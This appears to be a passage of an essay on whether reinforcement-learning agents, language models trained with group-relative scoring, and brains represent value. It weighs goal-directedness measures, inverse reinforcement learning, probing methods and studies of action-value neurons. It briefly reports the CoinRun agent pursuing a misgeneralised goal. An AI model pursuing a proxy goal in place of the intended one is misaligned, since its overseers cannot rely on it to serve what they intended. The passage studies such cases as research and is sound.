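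Byrnes compares the planner to a person whose desires are edited by a simple-minded demon. If the person's desire for something is 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire. He doesn't understand the world, so he adjusts the desire for whatever the person happens to be thinking about. He stops once the desires predict the rewards. So someone who learned as a child that sweets are rewarding, and later reads that certain brain signals predict the same rewards, doesn't automatically start to crave the signals, because the demon has no error left to correct. When the value function diverges from the reward, as happens with critics in unfamiliar situations, the planner misrepresents value and acts on the mistake.

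A planner needn't store its estimates of value. Butlin describes R-Max, an algorithm that learns one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each state. Before acting, it adds up the expected rewards along every sequence of actions to a fixed depth, then takes the first action of the best sequence. These totals exist only while the program is deciding, but they still count as representations because they carry information about future reward, determine the choice, and are wrong if the tables are wrong.

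In an actor-critic design, the critic is trained alongside an actor, which picks the actions. With the entries from the earlier example, a step from B to C produces an error of 0.4, which raises the critic's estimate for B and makes the actor more likely to go right from B. Engineers often discard the critic after training and deploy only the actor. The system clearly encoded value during training, but the deployed actor may hold only a strong tendency to go right. If so, it contains no value estimate that removing the reward at G could make false.

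The remaining design has no critic at any stage. Engineers use one such method, group relative policy optimization, to train language models. The model produces several answers to the same problem, and the training program scores each answer by comparing its reward with those of the others. Suppose that four answers to a mathematics problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, and their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from the mean, is also 0.5. The training program subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

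(1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1

The four answers therefore get scores, called advantages, of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the first and fourth answers more likely and the other two less likely.

Rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 10 would give the same advantages. A Q-table's entries grow tenfold if every reward does, but here the signal that changes the model doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If all four answers are right, their rewards all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. If only one is right, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

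The mean of 0.5, by contrast, estimates the problem's value, which is the reward to expect from it under the model's current policy. The estimate can be wrong, since a model that solves the problem 30 per cent of the time will sometimes get two answers out of four right. But the mean is part of the training program, which discards it after the update.

| Design | Value estimate in training | Value estimate after training |
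|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | One for each action | The same estimates, which pick the action |
| Planner with a learned value function | In the value function | The same function, which scores imagined futures |
| Actor with a critic | In the critic | None, unless the actor has developed one |
| Group-relative scoring | The group's mean reward, soon discarded | None, unless the network has developed one |

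### Value for learning and value for acting

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, and some neuroscientists have welcomed them as a way to do without value. The evidence that brains represent the value of actions is weaker than researchers once thought, and policy-gradient models can account for most of the same experiments. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) reply in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that these methods still need value for learning, though not for acting.

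Their argument rests on a theorem about how to improve a policy. If J is the policy's expected return, the direction in which to change its parameters is

∇J = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ].

The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that would make action *a* more likely in state *s*. The formula weights that change by Q(s, a), the value of the action, so actions with a high value are reinforced most. It averages the result over the states and actions that the policy leads to.

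The learner doesn't know Q, so it needs a substitute. The oldest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, uses the return that followed the action. Fox and Loewenstein stress that the immediate reward isn't enough. In the corridor, the steps from A and B earn 0, so an agent that used immediate reward would learn only to go right from C. Immediate reward is enough only in bandit problems, where reward and value are the same because each choice is rewarded at once and doesn't affect later ones. Experiments on animals and people often use bandit problems, and Fox and Loewenstein suspect that this has made policy-gradient learning seem less dependent on value than it is.

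They describe the values in a method such as REINFORCE as "volatile", because the learner calculates them, uses them to update the policy and discards them before the next episode. Q-learning instead keeps its values and derives a policy from them whenever it has to act. It can update after every step, while REINFORCE has to remember a whole episode first.

Both methods depend on value because of the problem they solve. Standard reinforcement learning defines a good policy as one with a high expected return, so any method that improves policies must evaluate them. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that anyone who wants to remove value from models of behaviour should question the assumptions behind that definition, such as exponential discounting and indifference to risk. They also mention an exception to their description, in which some variants keep a running trace of the actions taken and never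 compute a value directly, though one could calculate it from what they store.

A sampled return carries information about value, because actions with a high Q tend to be followed by high returns. The method's designers made the update use the return for that reason. But treating the return as a representation of value makes it hard to explain how the method succeeds. In the earlier example, the return is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so the state's value is 0.5. If each return represents that value, then every return misrepresents it, and the method succeeds without ever having a correct representation.

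There are reasons to count a single return as an estimate of value, since statisticians would call even one sample an estimate. If a bad action happens to yield a high return early, the learner takes it more often, and the natural explanation is that the learner overestimated the action. In the deterministic corridor, the return from B under the always-right policy is exactly 0.9, which is also B's value under that policy.

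REINFORCE relies on errors in the returns averaging out over many updates, so no single return has to be accurate. A return is therefore more like one toss of a coin, which is evidence about whether the coin is fair but not a judgement about it. The Monte Carlo method, by contrast, estimates value by averaging returns. By the same reasoning, the mean in group-relative scoring has a better claim to represent value than the single return in REINFORCE. Fox and Loewenstein are right that policy-gradient learning involves evaluation, but the sampled return gives only weak support to the stronger claim that every such learner represents value.

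It also matters whose representation of value it would be. Fox and Loewenstein argue that the agent is the entire algorithm, including the part that updates the policy. This is reasonable for an animal, which carries its learning machinery with it. But a company deploys a language model without the program that trained it or whatever evaluated its answers.

### Agents without value estimates

If Butlin is right, a system can act for the sake of later rewards without any estimate of value. In his 2022 paper, he first argues that Dretske's account counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned from correctly labelled pictures. It developed an internal pattern that correlates with pandas, and it learned to output "panda" because of that correlation. On Dretske's account, that output would be an action and AlexNet would be an agent.

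In Butlin's view, AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour. Its label for one picture does not affect which picture comes next, and even if it did, its learning rule would not take that effect into account. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it responds selectively to its inputs as a result of learning, and the process that produces these responses is sensitive to instrumental value. That means the process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

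DQN and R-Max are agents in Butlin's sense. So is a learner that averages Monte Carlo returns. It never represents which state an action leads to, but that state still affects the return, and the return affects what the system learns. For the same reason, a corridor agent that consists of three probabilities qualifies if it learned them from its returns, even though it has no value estimate. Agency in Butlin's sense is therefore no evidence that a system encodes value.

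Butlin excludes programs that solve bandit problems, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. He also excludes programs that plan with a model their programmer supplied, because they haven't learned. A harder case is a network that learns from labelled examples to copy everything a trained agent does, including going right from A, B and C. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its learning never responded to the consequences of its own actions. But he still counts a trained agent as an agent after engineers switch off its learning, because the right kind of history still explains its outputs.

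This has an odd result: if the copy and the original end up with identical parameters, one is an agent and the other isn't. Butlin accepts that history can make such a difference. Whether or not this is right about agency, it doesn't affect most of the question about encoding. If the original computes an estimate of value and chooses by it, an identical copy does too, and at most its estimate has a different function.

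Whether a language model that learns by group-relative scoring meets Butlin's criterion depends on what counts as one output. He says that a language system can produce one output for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affected its later inputs during training and it had a way to evaluate whole sequences. If each word is an output, both conditions hold, because each word becomes part of the input for the next and the reward goes to the complete answer. But if the whole answer is a single output, the model faces a bandit problem, which Butlin excludes. The word-by-word description fits the mechanism better, because the network selects words one at a time and training adjusts those selections. This ambiguity resembles Jiang's problem of where to draw an agent's boundary.

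Planning may also matter. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, holds that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. AlphaZero would qualify, while the corridor's Q-learner would be an agent only in the minimal sense. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a similar requirement for agency itself, since it makes the essential property of an agent the ability to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. A Q-table comes close to such a model, because it has an entry of 0.729 for going left from B, which the trained agent doesn't do. But that entry gives only how much reward would follow, not what would happen along the way.

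### Reward and desire

The reward theory of desire, a philosophical theory, ties wanting directly to reinforcement learning. Timothy Schroeder proposed it in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to the theory, to want something for its own sake is to have a mind in which representing that thing helps produce the reward signal that drives learning. If a woman wants her team to win, her brain treats news of a win as a reward. The pleasure she feels and the effort she makes are typical effects of the desire rather than the desire itself.

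On the reward theory, desire lies in what drives learning, so the corridor's high entry for B is something like an expectation that B leads to something rewarding, not a desire for B. It isn't obvious that the agent desires G either, because the engineer's program produces the reward when the agent arrives, and the agent's own representation of G plays no part in producing it. It is therefore an open question whether a reward somebody else specified can be the agent's own. Byrnes uses the word "desire" for whatever leads an agent to choose one available option over another, which in his planner is the learned value function.

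The main objection to the reward theory is that wanting seems to have more to do with acting than with learning. One can imagine a creature that never learns anything and still wants water, looks for it and drinks. A defender can answer that no human is like that, and that the theory is about what desire turns out to be in creatures like us. But artificial agents commonly act without learning. Once AlphaZero's training is over, reward signals no longer change it, so the reward theory seems to imply that it wants nothing. It still compares positions, picks the moves it estimates to be best, and loses games when those estimates are wrong. It encodes value either way, so the dispute is about whether to call this wanting.

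## The view that goals are patterns found in behaviour

Someone who plays chess against AlphaZero can predict many of its moves without knowing anything about its network. The player assumes that the program aims to win, works out which moves would help it win, and expects one of those. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, in which people predict from the laws of physics and what the system is made of, and with the design stance, in which they rely on what the system is for, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works.

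On Dennett's view, a system has a goal if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour better or with less effort than the alternatives. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) treats this idea mathematically, testing whether the intentional stance improves on the predictions of the physical stance. Effort has to count as well as accuracy, because a perfect physical description of AlphaZero's computer would predict every move, but nobody could use it during a game. A falling stone fails the test. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) note that a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly.

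In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explains why such goals are more than convenient fictions. He argues that data contain a pattern if they can be described in less space than an item-by-item list takes. For example, a record of 1,000 moves, each left or right, takes 1,000 bits in full. If all but ten of the moves are to the right, a description that lists only the exceptions takes about 90 bits. If the moves come from coin flips, there is almost never a description shorter than 1,000 bits. The 90-bit description is possible whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

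Dennett's view is weaker than full realism about inner values, on which an agent has a goal only if some state inside it represents that goal. Dennett requires only that something inside the agent produces the pattern. But he doesn't think observers invent goals, because they can attribute the wrong one. For example, someone who thinks the corridor agent wants to stay in A will expect it to go left, but it goes right.

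Dennett calls his position mild realism. He accepts that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no further fact to settle which is right. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) is only partly right to take the intentional stance to mean that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is goal-directed. Once the way of writing descriptions is fixed, how much a given description shortens the record of behaviour doesn't depend on the observer, though the observer's knowledge and computing power determine which descriptions are available to compare.

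### The same moves from a search and a table

The post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes an example in which Rohin Shah compares two noughts-and-crosses players to test intuitions about goals. One player uses the minimax algorithm. It follows every possible continuation to the end of the game, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the player, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other player looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. Shah finds the minimax player intuitively more goal-driven, even though the two make exactly the same moves.

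Suppose a minimax player and a lookup table make the same moves in a game. Anyone who judges them by those moves has to attribute the goal of winning to both. The minimax player calculates how good each option is, whereas the table contains only moves. So if goals are patterns in behaviour, an agent can have a goal without encoding value, and finding that an agent has a goal is no evidence about what it stores.

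The philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table to argue against judging minds by behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of a limited length. Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence in its replies would be that of its programmers. The same could be said of the noughts-and-crosses table, since its moves are good only because somebody, or some program, worked them out beforehand.

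Shah suggests that a system is goal-directed if one can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve the goal. If the rules of the game change so that three in a row loses, the minimax player starts avoiding lines, because it reads the rules before it searches, while the table keeps completing lines. The two players therefore behave differently, but only outside the ordinary game.

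The post compares Shah's distinction with one that psychologists draw between goal-directed behaviour, which depends on knowing what actions lead to, and habits, which a stimulus triggers more or less automatically. In reinforcement learning, the nearest counterpart is the difference between agents that learn a model of their environment and agents that don't. A commenter objected that some powerful agents without a model seem fairly goal-directed, such as AlphaZero with its search removed. The discussion also covered a program that has no model and solves mazes by following the wall on its right, yet seems to be trying to get out.

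A simpler description can predict a program's behaviour better than a goal does. In a maze whose walls are all connected, "it gets out" and "it follows the wall" both predict the maze program's behaviour well. If some walls are separate from the rest, the program may circle them forever, and only the wall-following rule predicts that.

Another commenter said that whether a system is an agent depends on how well an agent-shaped model fits it, not on the programmers' abstractions. This applies to both examples. The commenter added that parts of an agent may be implicit in a program. For instance, a programmer can write a wall-following rule without mentioning exits. On this view, the designer's description is one hypothesis about the system and should be judged by how well it predicts the system's behaviour.

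### Measuring how well a goal fits

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. Several groups have tried to supply one by making Dennett's test precise. Their definitions differ on whether a frozen policy, a trained policy that no longer learns, counts as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of description. A device description gives the system's response to each input, and an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Before seeing any behaviour, they treat the two kinds as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

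P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the probability that descriptions of that kind assigned to the observed behaviour, averaged over all the descriptions considered.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible devices reacted to the last move and to whatever was in the next cell. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles or turned at each wall, the device description was much more likely. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

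A frozen policy can count as an agent by this test. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, playing without search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win" is very short.

In the corridor, the result depends on which devices the observer considers. Suppose the agent has made ten runs from A to G, thirty steps in all. If G is the agent's only possible goal and every level of reliability is equally likely, the agent description gives those steps a probability of 1/31. A device that ignores its position and has a fixed but unknown tendency to go right also gives 1/31, so the probability of an agent is 50 per cent. If the observer instead considers a device with a separate unknown tendency for each of the three cells, that device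 gives (1/11)³, or 1/1331, and the probability of an agent rises to about 98 per cent.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the method on related grounds. When a system has very few possible behaviours, the description of its behaviour is already so short that a goal can't shorten it. The method also considers only what a system actually does. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, so the method might count the rock as an agent.

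Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, a mouse that is an agent will switch to choosing left. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

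By this definition, a frozen policy is generally not an agent. Suppose an engineer rewires the corridor agent so that its action "right" moves it left. The frozen policy keeps choosing "right" and never leaves A. If the engineer trains it again, it learns to choose "left", so Kenton and colleagues attribute agency to the training process instead. They treat a thermostat the same way, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The minimax player responds to new rules without retraining, so it could qualify as an agent by itself, unlike the table. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Butlin says that a trained system remains an agent after its learning stops, because of its history.

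MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They start from a goal, expressed as a utility function. For each level of success that an agent pursuing the goal might reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. They choose whichever of these policies best predicts the real one. The score is how much better it predicts than chance does:

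score = E[ Σ ( log P(action | goal) − log(1/n) ) ],

where n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the decisions, and E averages over what the real policy does.

In their simplest example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. In the corridor, the always-right policy makes three such choices on its way to G, so with discounted reward as the utility it scores 3 × 0.69, or about 2.08. A coin-flipping policy scores 0. The score depends only on the policy and the environment, so freezing the policy doesn't change it.

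One of their experiments separates the designer's goal from the pattern in the behaviour. On a grid with a cliff along one edge, they widened the rewarded area from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. Its score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a wider target is easier to reach by luck. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower goal than the designer's predicted its behaviour better.

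The scores depend heavily on what the analyst chooses to measure. Any policy without randomness can get the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, so the constantly twitching robot would count as perfectly goal-directed towards twitching. MacDermott and colleagues therefore usually measure the effects of actions instead of the actions themselves.

They also prove that if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an earlier one, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the distant one. In the corridor, the agent's first two steps affect whether it reaches G only by taking it to C. Those steps are therefore at least as good evidence that the agent wants to be in C as that it wants to reach G. Under the corridor's reward, C is only a means to G, but a measure based on those steps can't distinguish a terminal goal from an instrumental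 one.

Abel and colleagues argue that such measures disagree because whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in its behaviour count. A frozen policy may give different outputs for different inputs, and an observer who counts any such change will call it adaptive, while another will call it one fixed function. They make a parallel claim about goals, arguing that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of doing so. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise allows many ways of interpreting one system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle.

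| Account | What makes something an agent or goal-directed | The frozen always-right policy |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A goal explains its behaviour better than a rule for reacting to inputs | 50 or 98 per cent likely to be an agent after ten runs, depending on the rules considered |
| Kenton and colleagues | It would adapt if its actions had different effects | Not an agent, though its training process is |
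| MacDermott and colleagues | A goal predicts its actions better than chance | Scores the maximum for reaching G |
| Abel and colleagues | It meets the conditions for agency in a chosen frame of reference | An agent in some frames and not in others |

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The frozen policy reaches G reliably in the present corridor and would fail if the controls changed. Nobody disputes either fact, but the accounts differ over which one matters for agency. Someone who wants to predict where the policy will go tomorrow can use the high score from MacDermott and colleagues, while someone who plans to alter the controls should consider the verdict from Kenton and colleagues. Using the single word "agent" for both purposes is most of what remains arbitrary.

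### One walk, many rewards

A more serious difficulty is that the same behaviour fits many goals, including some absurd ones. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterizes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere. If every step in the corridor earns 0, every action has a value of 0, so going right is no better or worse than going left or choosing at random.

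The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, calls such solutions silly. To avoid them, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Going right from B beats going left by 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 under the original reward, but the two are equal under the zero reward.

Dennett's test gives a more principled reason to reject the zero reward, because it requires a goal to predict behaviour as well as be consistent with it. An agent with nothing to gain could do anything, so the zero reward gives no reason to expect three steps to the right. Under MacDermott and colleagues' method, every policy scores 0 for the zero reward, because the most random policy for an indifferent agent is a coin flip.

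Ng and Russell assumed that the agent acts optimally, but people make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore consider the harder problem of inferring both a reward and a planner, meaning whatever turns the reward into behaviour. They show that every policy fits at least three peculiar pairs. In the first, the agent is rewarded for whatever it does and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the second, that reward is negated and the agent always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. In the third, the reward is zero and the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged for ordinary pairs, such as the corridor's original reward and a planner that maximizes return.

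| Planner | Reward | Right from B | Left from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes return | 1 for entering G | 0.9 | 0.729 | Right |
| Minimizes return | −1 for entering G | −0.9 | −0.729 | Right |
| Maximizes the next reward | 1 for each step right | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Minimizes the next reward | −1 for each step right | −1 | 0 | Right |
| Goes right whatever the reward | 0 for everything | 0 | 0 | Right |

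The same holds in A and C. An agent that wants to reach G, one that hates G but seeks what it hates, and one that wants nothing would all walk the corridor exactly the same way.

### Simplicity and changed surroundings

Preferring the simplest explanation can't separate a reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and reversing both adds only two minus signs to that program. The programs for the three peculiar pairs are also close to the shortest possible. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce the policy, and a few extra instructions turn the policy into a peculiar pair.

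Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that a sensible account of a human being would be longer, because it would have to specify every bias. For instance, an irrelevant number that people have just seen can affect how much they are willing to pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that inferring preferences requires what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these. Their result depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is very short, but they argue that it holds for any reasonable language.

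Another reply is to watch the agent in different surroundings. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) suggests asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain, or putting a mouse in several environments. Suppose an engineer moves the corridor's exit to the left of A and lets the agent see where it is. If the agent wants to reach the exit, it will now go left. If it gets a reward for each step to the right, or goes right regardless, it will still go right. The CoinRun agent failed a test of this kind when it kept going right after researchers moved the coin.

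Under suitable assumptions, such tests can recover the reward almost completely. Cao and colleagues prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if an agent keeps some randomness in its choices, observing its behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition that is necessary and sufficient for this. These results narrow the argument from reward shaping, which took the environment and discount as fixed. But they assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann don't assume. They point out that watching an agent in more environments won't necessarily resolve their problem. Whatever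 the agent does when the exit moves, an observer can still say that it wants nothing and only follows a rule, such as going left when the exit is on the left.

This is less damaging to the pattern view than it sounds. Suppose the agent reaches the exit in a hundred different mazes. A list of its moves would be very long, while "it heads for the exit" is short. The hypothesis that the agent wants nothing can be equally short only if the planner it assigns to the agent contains a procedure for finding the exit. The same pattern is then still in the description, as part of the planner instead of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof builds its peculiar pairs this way, by running the original planner on the original reward. Under both hypotheses the behaviour is organized around the exit, and the difference is whether the exit is called a goal.

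A complete reversal is similar. An agent that minimizes a reward of −1 for entering G will seek G in every maze, just as one that maximizes a reward of +1 will. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the two hypotheses equal scores, and a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same 0.69 as one that always finds it. If having a goal just means reliably bringing something about, the two hypotheses about G are the same hypothesis written in different ways. Dennett in effect chooses the maximizing description by assuming that agents are rational. The difference matters a great deal for people, because a person can regret what they keep doing, and a machine meant to help them would do harm if it had the sign of their reward wrong.

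Changing the notation does not solve the problem of partial irrationality. Suppose that on every run the corridor agent goes back from B to A once before carrying on to G. Its only goal might be to reach G, with a fault that turns it round, or it might also value the extra visit to A. Both accounts predict the same steps. Altering the corridor may help distinguish them, because a fault triggered by B might disappear when the engineer removes B, but one can always redescribe the fault to fit the new behaviour.

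An agent that fails to adapt when its surroundings change may have a false belief rather than lack a goal. If the engineer moves the exit and the agent has no way to notice, an agent that wanted to reach the exit would still go right. Kenton and colleagues therefore require the agent to know about the change.

Under the pattern view, a researcher can justify the claim that a system seeks the exit and specify the range of mazes where it holds. This doesn't establish whether the system stores 0.9, −0.9 or nothing for B, because systems of all three kinds can take the same path. MacDermott and colleagues themselves see an advantage in examining a network's internal workings, since knowing its learned algorithm might show which outcomes it pursues, even in situations where nobody has observed it.

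## What has been found inside trained networks and brains

Two networks that take the same path through a maze may compute different things. To find out what they compute, researchers record their internal activations and train a probe, a simple model that uses the activations to predict some quantity, such as the true value of the agent's current state. If the probe predicts value well in new situations, the activations carry information about value, but the network may not use it. To show that the network uses this information, an experimenter has to change the activations and check that behaviour changes as predicted.

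### How a probe can mislead

Suppose that the network steering the corridor agent has three internal units that only register position. The first is 1 in cell A and 0 elsewhere, the second is 1 only in B, and the third is 1 only in C. A researcher trains a probe to predict the true value from these units, and the probe learns to compute

0.81 × (unit 1) + 0.9 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3).

This is correct in every cell, although nothing in the network concerns reward. The values are in the probe's weights, which it learned from the researcher's labels. If the labels had been three arbitrary numbers, the probe would have learned them just as well.

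That probe is linear, the simplest kind, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A more powerful probe can do more of the computation itself. If the activations encode the maze's layout, a large enough probe could locate the exit, count the steps to it and calculate the value, even if the network only follows the right-hand wall.

One check is to train the same probe on the raw input. If it does equally well there, the network may have contributed nothing. Another is to double the reward and retrain the agent. The values should then double, but this probe's answers could stay the same, in which case they would be wrong.

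The crudest intervention is to set activations to zero and measure the damage. Cutting a car's ignition cable stops the car, but that doesn't mean the cable measures anything. It is more informative to set an activation to a chosen level and predict the result, as when overwriting one entry of the Q-table made the corridor agent turn back at B.

An edit that doesn't affect behaviour may still have changed a real value estimate, because an agent may use its critic only for learning. To test such a critic, the experimenter would have to alter its output during training and see whether the policy learned the wrong thing.

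### Value neurons that were not there

In neuroscience, a correlation can easily be mistaken for encoded value. Many researchers have recorded neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives dopamine, while an animal learned which of two actions brought more reward. They reported that between 12 and 40 per cent of the neurons, depending on the statistical threshold, represented the value of one of the actions.

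Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied the standard analysis to simulated neurons, so they knew what each neuron encoded. A simulated Q-learner chose repeatedly between two actions, whose chances of reward changed from one block of trials to the next. For example, the first action was rewarded 10 per cent of the time in one block and 90 per cent in another, while the second stayed at 50 per cent. The analysis estimates both action values on every trial from the learner's choices and rewards. It then counts a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing is significantly related to exactly one of the two estimates.

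The analysis classified 42 per cent of the simulated neurons as encoding an action value, both when they did encode one and when their firing rates drifted at random, unconnected to the task. It also classified 36 per cent of neurons recorded from a monkey's motor cortex and 23 per cent from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats this way, although the values came from a simulated learner unrelated to either recording.

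These errors occur because action values change gradually during learning and many neurons' firing rates also drift slowly, so the two often rise or fall together by chance. The significance test treats each trial as independent evidence, but when firing drifts, the rate on each trial is largely the same as on the one before. Collecting more trials doesn't help, and for neurons whose firing rates wander randomly it makes the errors more frequent, because a smaller effect is enough to reach significance as the number of trials grows.

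Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with action values from other days as well as from the day it was recorded. If a match is accidental, another day's values should fit about as well. When they applied this test to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32 per cent to 3.6 per cent. However, the test detected only 29 per cent of the simulated neurons that did encode an action value. The result shows that the original count was unreliable, but it doesn't show that the striatum lacks such neurons. They conclude only that better experiments are needed to test the claim.

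They also found a second source of error, which matters more for artificial networks. They simulated a learner that stores a single number, W, and chooses the first action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−W)).

The REINFORCE rule adjusts W after each reward, and the learner never stores the value of either action. One can still fit a Q-learning model to its choices and calculate two "action values" from the fit. Among neurons that encoded only the probability of choosing the first action, 38 per cent were classified as action-value neurons, compared with the 9.5 per cent expected by chance. Such a neuron is related to both action values, in opposite directions. In noisy data, often only one of these relations reaches significance, and the analysis treats the other as absent.

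Any network that picks actions must carry information about which action it will pick, and it tends to be more likely to pick better actions. A probe for value may therefore be detecting the policy. The volatile values that Fox and Loewenstein find in REINFORCE don't show that the neurons mistaken for value neurons encode value after all, because the learner has discarded those values by the time it chooses again.

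Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing their own recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys. They used four tests designed to allow for slow drift, and checked on simulated data that each gave only about 5 per cent false positives. With three of the tests, they found more action-value neurons than chance would produce in every area of the rat brain they examined except one part of the striatum. The fourth test, the comparison with other days, gave lower counts, but they were still above chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues think this test may be too strict for their experiments, because the better option always changed sides between blocks of about 40 trials. One day's action values therefore resembled or mirrored another's, and even a genuine action-value neuron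 would have matched the values from both days.

They also tested whether the neurons might encode the policy or the value of the state, using the difference between the two action values as a stand-in for the policy and the sum as a stand-in for the value of the state. Most action-value neurons were related to the sum, the difference or both. Depending on the brain area, 0 to 23 per cent responded to action value alone. The correlation with value looks real, but it is mixed with signals for other quantities, and recordings can't show whether the animal uses these values to choose.

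### Whether brains store economic value

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, question whether brains ordinarily choose by value at all. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, is the region researchers most often credit with representing value. Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that also covers food, water and free time. They point out that this corresponds to reward in reinforcement learning, not to the expected sum of future rewards, though adding up different kinds of reward seems to require such a scale.

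Hayden and Niv borrow a comparison from the economist Milton Friedman. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he had mastered geometry, whether or not he has. Economists likewise say that people choose as if they compared values, and mostly leave open whether anyone really does. Hayden and Niv think that many neuroscientists have gone further and assumed that the brain contains these values.

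One reason for doubt is that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no values assigned to the three can produce that pattern. Different ways of measuring how much people value something also give different answers, which suggests that people work out their preferences when someone asks. Simple rules can explain many choices without any values. For example, a person might compare two options on one feature and go on to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. Neurons that seem to track value might be tracking attention or planned movements, which also vary with value. Hayden and Niv accept that brains can calculate values when they have to, but think animals and people more often learn directly what to do.

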